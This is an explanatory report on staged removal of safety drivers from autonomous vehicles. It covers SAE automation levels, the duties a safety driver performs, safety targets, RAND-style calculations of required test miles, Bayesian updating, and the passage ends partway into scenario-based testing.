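# Removing the human driver from autonomous vehicles: staged deployment and safety cases

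## What changes when the human driver is removed

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that can drive itself on public roads under certain conditions. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Developers test these vehicles with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the ADS and can take over at once. Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote that in a new area its staff first drive by hand, then the ADS drives under a trained operator, and the operator leaves only when the company has judged the vehicle ready. Driving with no safety driver or other staff aboard, with or without passengers, is called rider-only operation.

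Removing the operator may leave the software unchanged, but it takes away the person who would have caught the software's mistakes and who also did several jobs that few people would think of as driving.

### The levels of driving automation

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose voluntary *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). ISO has since marked it for revision, but the 2021 edition remains the published one. "Driving" here means steering, braking and accelerating, watching the surroundings and responding to them, but not choosing the destination.

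| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who copes when the feature cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human, with help in steering or speed | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human, with help in steering and speed | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | ADS, in set conditions | Human, when prompted |
| 4 | High driving automation | ADS, in set conditions | ADS |
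| 5 | Full driving automation | ADS, everywhere | ADS |

An automation level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. It also describes the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human does. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and is driving negligently. A level therefore does not measure safety. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org, treats a developer's statement of level and operating conditions as a promise to the public, which the developer may or may not be able to keep.

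Those operating conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the developer designed the ADS. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the ODD for the truck developer's first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. The trucks could drive by day and night at up to 75 mph, in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. A claim that those trucks are safe applies only to those conditions, so it does not cover driving on an icy mountain road.

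At Level 2, the human supervises throughout, even when the car allows hands off the wheel. The developer has to show that an attentive driver can catch the system's errors and that the car keeps the driver attentive. UN rules for these systems require constant driver monitoring. At Level 4, the ADS must do all the driving within its ODD and bring the vehicle to safety by itself when it cannot continue. The developer therefore has to show that the system's errors are rare and mild enough to be acceptable with nobody there to catch them.

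Level 3 is an awkward middle case, because the ADS drives while a person stays ready to take over. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes several carmakers' retreat from Level 3 to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system is driving. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series. Much earlier, Waymo had tested systems that relied on a person for safety, and the results convinced the company to aim for Level 4, which needs no human backup.

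### The jobs of a safety driver

The human driver's most obvious job is to notice a hazard and take over. On Aurora's test trucks, a pilot with a commercial licence does this by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, sometimes before anything has gone wrong. A co-pilot, if present, follows what the ADS perceives on a laptop and warns the pilot of anything odd. Nobody outside the vehicle replaces these two, so the sensors and software must detect the hazard and avoid it in time. They must also detect their own limits, as a driver does when slowing down in fog. Aurora's system continually checks the range and quality of its sensor signals and washes a dirty lens with air and fluid. If that is not enough, the truck slows down or pulls over.

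A human driver is also a mechanical backup. When the steering or braking system fails in an ordinary car, the driver can often still turn the wheel or push the pedal hard enough to stop. Waymo therefore specifies redundant braking and steering actuators, having judged that the single systems available to it failed too often for driverless use. Its vehicles also have a second computer that can bring them to a safe stop if the main one fails. Aurora duplicates steering, braking, computing, power management, energy storage and communications, and it separates and isolates the duplicates to keep them from failing together.

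Without a driver to judge how to respond to a fault, a Level 4 vehicle must detect the fault and, if it cannot continue, bring itself to a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Aurora's fault management system runs constant health checks and maps each failure to a response that engineers chose in advance. After a tyre blowout, for instance, it checks the rest of the truck and pulls over when and where it safely can.

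Stopping can be dangerous. A truck on the shoulder of a busy freeway is a hazard, so Aurora's trucks try to reach chosen pullover spots on frontage roads. In Waymo's cars, the lower-level computers apply the brakes after a total failure, but a car with a milder fault drives on to somewhere suitable, such as a side street. A developer who claims that a vehicle can always reach a minimal risk condition should therefore be able to say where it will stop, and after which failures.

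An ADS may be unable to determine how to proceed even when there is no fault or immediate danger, for example when a road is closed in an unusual way or the system cannot classify an object ahead. Companies handle these situations with remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere give the ADS information or advice while it keeps control. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) calls the conditions in which a vehicle requests this help "triggers". The British standards body BSI (2023) also counts advice to passengers and other road users as remote assistance.

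*Remote driving* (FAME, 2025), following SAE, defines a remote driver as a person who steers and brakes in real time and may overrule the ADS. This is human driving over a radio link, not automation. Waymo and Aurora both state that they do not use remote driving. Aurora's trucks follow a remote specialist's suggestion only when the ADS can do so safely. Waymo's cars do not need a constant connection to operate safely.

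The distinction matters for the decision to remove a driver, because a remote assistant who responds to the vehicle's requests cannot catch a hazard that the vehicle has failed to detect. "Teleoperation" still has no consistent meaning, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing in a UN regulation. Removing the driver also introduces the risk that a tired assistant will give poor advice. AVSC (2026) published a best practice in August on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants, which also covers their screen design and well-being.

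Without a driver on board, other staff must talk to passengers and retrieve stopped cars. Waymo's ride service therefore includes rider support and roadside assistance as well as dispatching and remote assistance, and the company assesses the safety of the service as a whole. For trucks, part of this work moves to the ends of the route. Aurora planned to run its trucks between terminals where its own staff would inspect them before and after each trip.

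The last group of duties arises after a crash or during a police stop. When an Aurora truck detects a collision, it alerts a remote specialist, and once it has stopped completely it immobilises itself so that it cannot roll into people nearby. Amber lights above the side mirrors then flash alternately to signal that first responders may approach, call a phone number and open a lockbox of documents. Aurora sends its own response team to the scene, and data from an onboard recorder replaces the account a driver would have given.

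The law is also changing. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, police can cite the company for a moving violation when no human driver is present, as Rodriguez reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). The emergency-response duties in those rules took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

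Companies sometimes use an onboard monitor, also called an observer or safety monitor, as a stage between a safety driver and an empty vehicle. The monitor rides in the vehicle but doesn't drive it. Some monitors can stop the vehicle and others can't, and the job title alone doesn't show which. A monitor with a stop button still does part of the work of noticing hazards, but if the monitor has no controls, the ADS must do all of it.

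### Three kinds of hazard and two standards

A safety driver compensates for very different kinds of failings, which a developer has to find before removing the driver. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo divides hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, into three types. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement, come from the design of the platform. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to other road users, come from the way the ADS drives, whether or not anyone intended it. Operational hazards, such as badly secured cargo, come from the setting in which the vehicle works.

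Two ISO standards help engineers search for hazards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Favarò and colleagues warn against matching ISO 26262 with architectural hazards and ISO 21448 with behavioural ones. An electronic malfunction can cause bad driving, and an analysis under ISO 21448 can change the choice of sensors.

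Both standards fit a driverless vehicle imperfectly. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its probability, its severity and its controllability, which is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. A safety driver supplies much of that controllability, which is lost when the driver is removed. The ADS may well be able to control a hazardous event, but Favarò and colleagues noted in 2023 that the standard evaluation did not count this and that the industry was still working towards a consensus. Waymo pointed out in 2020 that the edition of ISO 21448 at the time was intended for emergency intervention and driver assistance systems, though it allowed for use at higher levels of automation with a caution that additional measures might be necessary.

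Aurora uses ISO 21448 to sort scenarios by whether anyone has thought of them and whether the ADS can handle them. Ice is a known danger that the ADS cannot handle, so the trucks stay off icy roads. The worst scenarios are those that nobody has thought of and the ADS cannot handle. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry wind turbine blades, though Aurora's own trucks have met such loads and can respond to them. A safety driver who had never seen such a load would very probably keep clear of it anyway. Engineers reduce the number of these unknown scenarios through analysis, simulation and road testing. Those that are left contribute to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures.

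### Why supervised miles do not settle the matter

Supervised testing measures how the vehicle and the human perform together, but the decision to remove the driver requires knowing how the vehicle performs alone. By September 2020, for example, Waymo's vehicles had covered more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those miles, less than 0.4%, were driverless. On the rest, a trained person was ready to step in.

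A supervised mile without a crash may mean that the ADS drove well, or that the human prevented a crash. Takeovers are just as hard to interpret. Aurora trains its operators to intervene when they believe an unsafe situation might develop, so some of their interventions will have prevented nothing. Crash counts alone therefore overstate the ADS's safety, while treating every takeover as an averted crash understates it.

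Developers try to separate the software's contribution from the human driver's with counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event to estimate what would have happened if the human had not intervened. Waymo needs to simulate only the moments after a takeover, because the real software was driving until then, and it regards the simulation as highly credible for that reason. The result still depends on a model of how people nearby would have reacted. Waymo acknowledged a fair degree of uncertainty about those reactions, and more when the other person is a pedestrian or cyclist.

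Supervised driving also leaves the systems and procedures that will replace the operator untested unless the company deliberately tests them. When an operator is on board, the operator steers a damaged truck to the shoulder and talks to the police. Aurora therefore maintains separate safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, for supervised and driverless trucks. The supervised case rests partly on claims about the operators' hiring and training and about how easily they can control the vehicle. Those claims no longer apply once the operators leave, so the driverless case needs others in their place. Waymo wrote that it examines a vehicle in most detail when it is about to remove the operator, because the operator helps keep the risk down.

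In rough order, a developer sets a safety target, gathers evidence from supervised driving, writes the safety case and decides whether a particular release of the software and hardware is ready. It then withdraws supervision in steps, with whatever permits the law requires. Afterwards, it must monitor the vehicles' record on the road and respond to failures.

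## Setting a safety target and counting the miles needed to prove it

Before removing the safety driver, a developer has to decide how safe the vehicle must be. Developers and regulators mostly choose among three targets: absence of unreasonable risk, a positive risk balance, and the standard of a careful and competent driver. A vehicle can meet one target and fail another, and only the positive risk balance translates directly into a number of test miles.

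### Three safety targets

The industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that society would accept the risk that remains. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen say this is the prevailing criterion in the United States and the European Union, while Britain's is risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Absence of unreasonable risk is also Waymo's top-level goal for its rider-only service. The phrase contains no number, so a developer has to turn it into conditions that engineers can check. Waymo breaks down the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria that a release must meet before the company approves it.

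A positive risk balance means that the vehicles cause less harm than human drivers would in the same driving. The idea comes largely from an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission accepted some technically unavoidable risk as long as the balance was positive. Koopman and Widen report that German carmakers in particular have since used positive risk balance as their main guide to acceptable safety.

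British law uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, which concerns how the vehicle drives. It compares the vehicle with a good driver, whereas an average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it applies to each manoeuvre as well as to the yearly total. Koopman and Widen propose a similar standard, under which a computer driver should not do anything that would count as negligence in a person, meaning a failure to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would. Waymo judges how well its system avoids collisions by comparing it with a modelled driver of this sort, who is unimpaired and watching the conflict develop.

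Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical case in which automated vehicles meet one of these targets but fail others. The vehicles cut total road deaths by half, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. The risk balance is strongly positive. But a careful driver slows down and stops for a school bus, so the vehicles fail the careful-driver standard, and few people would call the remaining risk reasonable.

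A fleet can also fail in the opposite way. In another of their examples, robotaxis brake in ways that following drivers do not expect, and are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The following driver is blamed every time, so the robotaxis have a good record when judged by legal fault. But if these crashes outweigh the ones the fleet avoids elsewhere, its risk balance is negative. Koopman and Widen therefore want a developer to beat the human rate for both at-fault crashes and all crashes.

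### Choosing the human drivers for comparison

Whether a vehicle achieves a positive risk balance depends heavily on which human drivers the developer compares it with. According to a slide presentation by Koopman (2024), alcohol or drugs are involved in 28% of deaths and speed in 26%, a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old, and deaths per mile differ between US states by a factor of 3.4. Road type matters as much, since deaths per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous class of road are about five times those on its turnpike. A developer that tests on easy roads and compares the result with a national average could make its vehicles appear several times safer than human drivers even if they drive no better.

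Vehicle age can also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen describe this problem as a "risk subsidy." Suppose that automated vehicles have 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet, but only because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver makes the new car more dangerous than a human driver would, but the benefit of the better brakes hides the added risk. They cite an analysis of a supervised automation feature in which early adopters had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

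Comparing autonomous vehicles with sober, attentive drivers would remove some of these problems, but nobody has the data. Calculating a crash rate requires counts of both crashes and miles. Police reports often show whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but as Waymo points out, nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk or distracted. A developer can model how a careful driver would respond in a particular conflict, but cannot readily calculate how many crashes careful drivers have per million miles. Calculations of how many test miles are needed therefore almost always use the average driver.

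### Is slightly better than human good enough?

The best-known argument for a low threshold comes from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. In 2017 its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated vehicles on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

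| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Vehicles become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | At launch |
| Vehicles drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early launch saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined, and over the short term in nearly all of them, according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

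The result depends on Kalra and Groves's assumption that automated vehicles improve by driving on more roads in more conditions, so that widespread use makes them safer sooner. In the early-launch scenario, the vehicles are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the strict policy allows any on sale. Early launch also gives buyers twenty more years to get used to the vehicles, and RAND calls time the most important factor. A developer can also collect miles with safety drivers aboard, but RAND argued that small supervised fleets collect them slowly.

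Kalra did not recommend launching at 10%. She warned that a crash, even one involving a relatively safe vehicle, could set off a backlash that stopped the industry and so caused the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold probably lay between just better than average and nearly perfect, but said nobody had an accepted way to tell when a vehicle had reached any given one. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

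Koopman objects that the total number of lives saved does not show who bears the risk. Launching early in the expectation of later improvement puts today's road users at risk, without their agreement, for the benefit of future road users. Risk can also shift from one group to another while the total falls. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In a presentation to San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman (2023) argued that policy should instead follow the principle "do no harm".

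He also objects that a good average can conceal negligent driving. Automated vehicles could reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, for example, and still cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. Forty years of good driving would not excuse a human driver in court, and Koopman and Widen see no reason why a fleet's average should excuse a company. Koopman expects the public to reason the same way. He writes in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that after each dramatic crash, people will ask whether a human driver would have done better.

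Not all of these objections count against Kalra and Groves. Their permissive policy admits only vehicles that are already safer than average, so it does not accept more total deaths now for fewer later. The objection about present and future road users has more force against companies that launch without knowing whether their vehicles are safer. Koopman and Widen point to the pedestrian killed by an Uber test vehicle in 2018, long before a death in testing would have been expected at the human rate. The objections about pedestrians and stop signs apply even if the average is correct. Koopman and Widen conclude that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, because a developer who can show one still has to look at who gets hurt and how.

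Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues (2018), which found that people might tolerate autonomous vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that the vehicles would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

### Miles without a crash

A year before the work with Groves, Kalra and another RAND colleague, Paddock, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far automated vehicles would have to drive for test driving alone to show that they had reached a safety threshold. In their simplest case, the vehicle never fails during the test.

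Suppose the vehicle causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the same on every mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). Now let r be the target rate, the highest that the developer would accept. If the vehicle were really that dangerous, a long run without a death would be unlikely, and it becomes more unlikely with every mile. For 95% confidence, the developer drives until such a run would have had only a 5% chance, so e^(−rn) = 0.05. Solving for n gives:

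miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / target rate

At 95% confidence, the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3.00. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the required distance is 3.00 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle with the human death rate, or a worse one, would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It is easily misread as the probability that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. The requirement falls to about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

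A vehicle can also fail this test despite being safer than human drivers. One that is twice as safe would be expected to cause about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and has only a 22% chance of causing none, as the test requires. Even a vehicle ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. The 275 million miles are therefore a minimum, and a developer who expects some deaths has to plan for many more miles.

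Kalra and Paddock worked out two such cases. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a developer needs to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. In the second case, a vehicle whose true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate must drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of passing a statistical test showing that it is significantly safer, and about 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. People quote both mileages, and both are in the RAND report, so neither corrects the other. The study also appeared as a journal article. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) recalled from memory that the two versions had the same or similar material.

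By the same method, showing the 10% reduction in deaths required by Kalra and Groves's permissive policy would take about 51 billion miles, at 95% confidence and 80% power. A regulator therefore could not apply the policy by counting deaths before launch, since the vehicles would have to be in mass use before anyone knew whether they met the threshold.

### Commoner harms, and the cost of one crash

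Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a developer can learn about them much sooner. Waymo publishes human benchmark rates for the cities where it operates, adjusted to the areas where its cars drive. The table below applies the formula to those rates at 95% confidence.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
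| Death (US, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 435 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14.3 million | 22.6 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 2.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.3 million |

The first row counts people killed and the others count vehicles in crashes, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the difference in scale is clear. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would cover 14.3 million miles in about eight months and 0.8 million in about two weeks.

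The last column follows from the same reasoning. If the expected number of crashes over the test is m, the chance of having none is e^(−m) and the chance of having exactly one is m × e^(−m). A developer who wants to allow for one crash needs these two chances to add up to no more than 5%, which happens when m reaches 4.74. The multiplier therefore rises from 3.00 to 4.74, making the test 58% longer. Allowing for two crashes raises the multiplier to 6.30.

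A developer must choose the multiplier before the test starts. Suppose a company plans to drive 14.3 million miles, but has one serious crash along the way and extends the test to 22.6 million. A vehicle no better than human drivers could then pass with either no serious crashes in the first 14.3 million miles or one in the full 22.6 million. Its chance of passing is 7.6%, so the company can no longer claim 95% confidence.

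The target also takes more miles to prove in cities where human drivers have fewer serious-injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for the human rate of these crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. The formula therefore requires about 7.7 million miles without such a crash in San Francisco and 30 million in Phoenix.

A large supervised test programme could cover these distances, but the developer has to use counterfactual simulation to add back the crashes that safety drivers prevented. If the simulation indicates that one takeover probably prevented a serious crash, the required distance rises from 14.3 million to 22.6 million miles. Whether the developer meets the target can therefore depend on how it judges a handful of takeovers.

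### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that a crash on one mile does not make a crash on another more likely. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing surroundings can violate both assumptions, but they consider this constant-rate model a useful approximation in practice.

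The assumption that crashes are independent is especially doubtful for a fleet, because every vehicle runs the same software. A human who misreads a dark traffic signal has one crash, but if the power fails across a city and the software misreads dark signals, hundreds of cars may make the same mistake on the same evening. Koopman and Widen list power cuts, overloaded mobile networks and faulty updates as events that could cause many severe crashes at once. Millions of crash-free miles driven with working signals give very little information about how the fleet would behave in a power cut.

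The test miles must also resemble the miles the vehicle will drive without a safety driver. Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, for example, so they cannot support a claim about freeway driving. If the developer widens the operational design domain after the test, the test miles will not cover the new roads and conditions.

The human rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known, which made their totals smaller, but they pointed out that many injuries and crashes go unreported and that the rate changes. American deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman and Widen later put the rate at one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. With those rates, the formula gives about 222 million and 575 million miles, so a vehicle with just enough miles to meet the American requirement would have less than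 half the miles needed in Britain.

The condition developers break most often is that the vehicle must stay the same. A clean record applies to the software and hardware that produced it. Koopman wrote in his mailing-list post that every software update, perhaps every week, potentially invalidates previous experience. Taken literally, this would reset the count to zero with each release, and no developer would ever complete 14.3 million miles on one version, let alone 275 million.

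Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking routinely combine systems from several manufacturers. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect so far, but it doesn't establish whether a new release is safe. Waymo says it addresses that through its safety framework and safety case, by testing each new configuration against acceptance criteria. Its total of 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026 is close to RAND's 275 million, but the two figures are not equivalent. Waymo's total spans many releases, and the company says it still has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

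### Starting from what the developer already knows

The zero-failure formula does not account for design reviews, simulation or a well-tested backup system, so a developer who has all of these must drive as many miles as one who has none. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence through a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown death rate that the analyst then updates with the results of the road test.

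The prior is hard to justify. Nobody knows enough to specify a complete distribution, and when the test contains few deaths or none, the result depends heavily on the shape the analyst chose. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference that requires less from the developer, who states only a goal for the death rate, the probability that the vehicle already meets it, and a floor below which no vehicle's rate could fall. The analyst then considers every distribution that fits those statements and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

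When the test has no deaths, the least favourable distribution is simple. With probability θ, the vehicle's death rate exactly equals the goal, ε. Otherwise its rate is only just above the target, p, so that clean miles do as little as possible to rule it out. For a required confidence of c, the distance is:

miles = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took RAND's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and set the goal at a hundredth of that rate. A developer who is already 90% confident of having met the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

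Most of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior belief. A developer who starts out 90% confident only has to reach 95%, and one who starts at 95% needs no test miles under the formula. The formula matches RAND's figure when prior confidence is just under 50%. A less ambitious safety goal also raises the requirement. A developer who is 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles, but one who is 90% confident that it is twice as safe needs 137 million. If the belief is only that the vehicle is 10% safer, the requirement is 685 million.

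A developer therefore needs very good reasons to be 90% sure, before any test driving, that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine-learning software, that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify it by conventional means and look up how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later turned out to have faults. This is a sensible source of confidence, but it may not be enough to show that the vehicle is a hundred times safer, because stopping the vehicle cannot prevent every fatal crash.

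Under the same assumptions, including a floor of one death in a thousand trillion miles, a single death raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The ordinary formula would require 435 million after one death. The least favourable distribution now places the developer's 90% belief on a vehicle so close to perfect that even one death is nearly impossible. The death therefore shifts most of the belief to the vehicle being worse than the target, and it takes a very long record without deaths to shift it back. A company that chooses this method for its lower mileage should commit in advance to meeting the higher requirement if a death occurs.

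Conservative methods can also mislead when the records are too crude. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to overrule a vehicle's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that a failure happened, the assessor has to guess which kind it was, and Salako and Muhammad found that even apparently cautious ways of using such data can give dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their calculations also assume that each event is labelled correctly, but in practice someone has to use simulation to determine whether an intervention was necessary.

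### Predicting deaths from milder crashes

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a developer might measure the injury rate and infer the death rate from it. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each crash with a serious injury or a death. If the ratio were the same for an automated vehicle, 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would also be evidence about its rate of serious crashes.

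There is little reason to expect the same ratio, because software fails in different situations from people. By June 2026, Waymo's injury crashes were 82% below the human benchmark, and its crashes with serious injury or death were 95% below. If serious crashes had also been only 82% below, there would have been more than three times as many, although this comparison is uncertain because only about three occurred. Part of the reason for the difference may be that other drivers still run into the back of Waymo's cars. Injury crashes of that type were only 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% for those with other vehicles at intersections.

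The prediction erred on the side of caution in that case, but it could understate the risk with another system. Koopman told the San Francisco authority that people are imperfect drivers but good at avoiding the worst crashes. A vehicle that never scrapes a parked car may still fail to recognise a person lying in the road, and a low rate of minor crashes would not reveal that failure. Waymo has published a more elaborate method of predicting severe outcomes from frequent milder ones. Koopman and Widen question how accurate any such prediction will be for deaths, especially because one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

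Data on milder crashes are most useful for finding safety problems. If a vehicle has a higher rate of injury crashes than human drivers do, the developer has good reason to keep the safety driver, whatever the death rate turns out to be. A low injury rate supports a claim about deaths only if the developer can also show that the system copes with the situations in which people die.

### Carrying evidence over to a new release

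A new release usually shares most of its software with the old one, so discarding all the earlier miles seems wasteful, but counting them all is risky because a small change can introduce a serious fault. Zhao and colleagues developed a compromise in which the developer states how confident it is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and the method calculates how many further miles the new version needs.

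In the example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to support the human-level target. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, all of those miles count for the new version and it needs none of its own. If the developer is 99% confident, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed with no earlier miles to count.

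Zhao and colleagues explain why that last result looks absurd. The assessment of the old version started from a 90% belief that it was a hundred times safer than people. For the new version, the developer has made only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. If the evidence from design and verification applies equally to the new version, the developer should say so and assess it on that basis. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the update made things worse adds 19 million miles to the driving required.

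The same calculation applies when a developer moves from one city to another, except that it uses the developer's confidence that the new city is no more dangerous instead of its confidence in the new software. In either case, more miles on the old version do not always help. After the old version has driven an enormous distance without a death, the analyst is nearly certain that it is extremely safe. Almost all of the remaining doubt is then about whether the new version is worse, and only miles on the new version can remove it.

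More common harms take far fewer miles to test for. Serious-injury crashes are about 19 times as frequent as deaths in the rates above, so under equivalent assumptions a new release would need about one million miles instead of 19 million. Waymo says its vehicles now drive millions of miles a week, and a fleet of that size could collect the evidence within days. A company preparing to remove its first safety drivers does not have a fleet that large, so it would need to freeze its software for weeks or months, or rely on other evidence that the update is harmless.

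Salako and Muhammad describe later work that ties these calculations to the size of the launch. Under "confidence bootstrapping", a developer uses the miles already driven to support a claim about a limited amount of future driving, and extends the claim as more safe miles accumulate. A small launch can be defensible without proof of a low death rate because few deaths would be expected over so few miles. Over its first million miles, a fleet with the human death rate of 2013 would be expected to cause 0.011 deaths, and one ten times as dangerous, 0.11. Over 100 million miles, the more dangerous fleet would be expected to cause about 11 deaths.

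## Gathering evidence while a human still supervises

A developer cannot drive enough supervised miles before its first driverless launch to measure the fatality rate reliably. It therefore combines several tests: running the software in simulation, connecting real components to a simulated road, staging dangerous situations on a closed course, and driving on public roads with a safety driver.

### What each kind of test can show

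Simulation lets a developer test every new version of the software in thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Engineers can also repeat a situation while changing a single detail, such as the speed of an oncoming car. But a simulation contains only what its builders put into it. Test staff at nine companies told Song, Gao and colleagues (*In the Driver's Seat*, 2026) that simulated sensors, materials and reflections can differ from real ones. Pure software simulation also leaves out hardware failures and delays.

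Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the vehicle's real computers, brakes or steering to a simulated road, so it can reveal some of those failures and delays. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that this testing does not make the simulated camera images or lidar returns more realistic.

Engineers can inject a fault into a complete vehicle on a closed course by disabling or corrupting one of its parts while the vehicle is driving. Waymo sets performance requirements for its brakes and steering, both with and without faults, and checks them in hardware-in-the-loop and closed-course tests. A fault-injection test can show that the backup brakes stop the car when the main ones fail, but not how often the main brakes will fail or what happens after a fault that nobody thought to inject.

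Supervised driving on public roads exposes the whole vehicle to real people, who do things no engineer thought to simulate. Dangerous situations are rare, so developers also replay the recorded sensor data through newer software, which Waymo calls a simulated deployment. This can cover far more miles than a test fleet could drive with the new version and reveal that an update mishandles a situation the old version handled well. However, the recorded road users cannot respond to anything the new software does differently unless engineers model their responses.

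### How scenario-based testing works

Most testing in simulation and on closed courses uses scenarios, which are short descriptions of how a traffic situation develops. Engineers start with a description in ordinary language, such as a car pulling out of a driveway in front of the ADS vehicle. They translate it into a computer-readable form and give each relevant detail a range of values, such as 15 to 30 mph for the ADS vehicle's speed. Then they pick exact values from those ranges, and each combination becomes one test.

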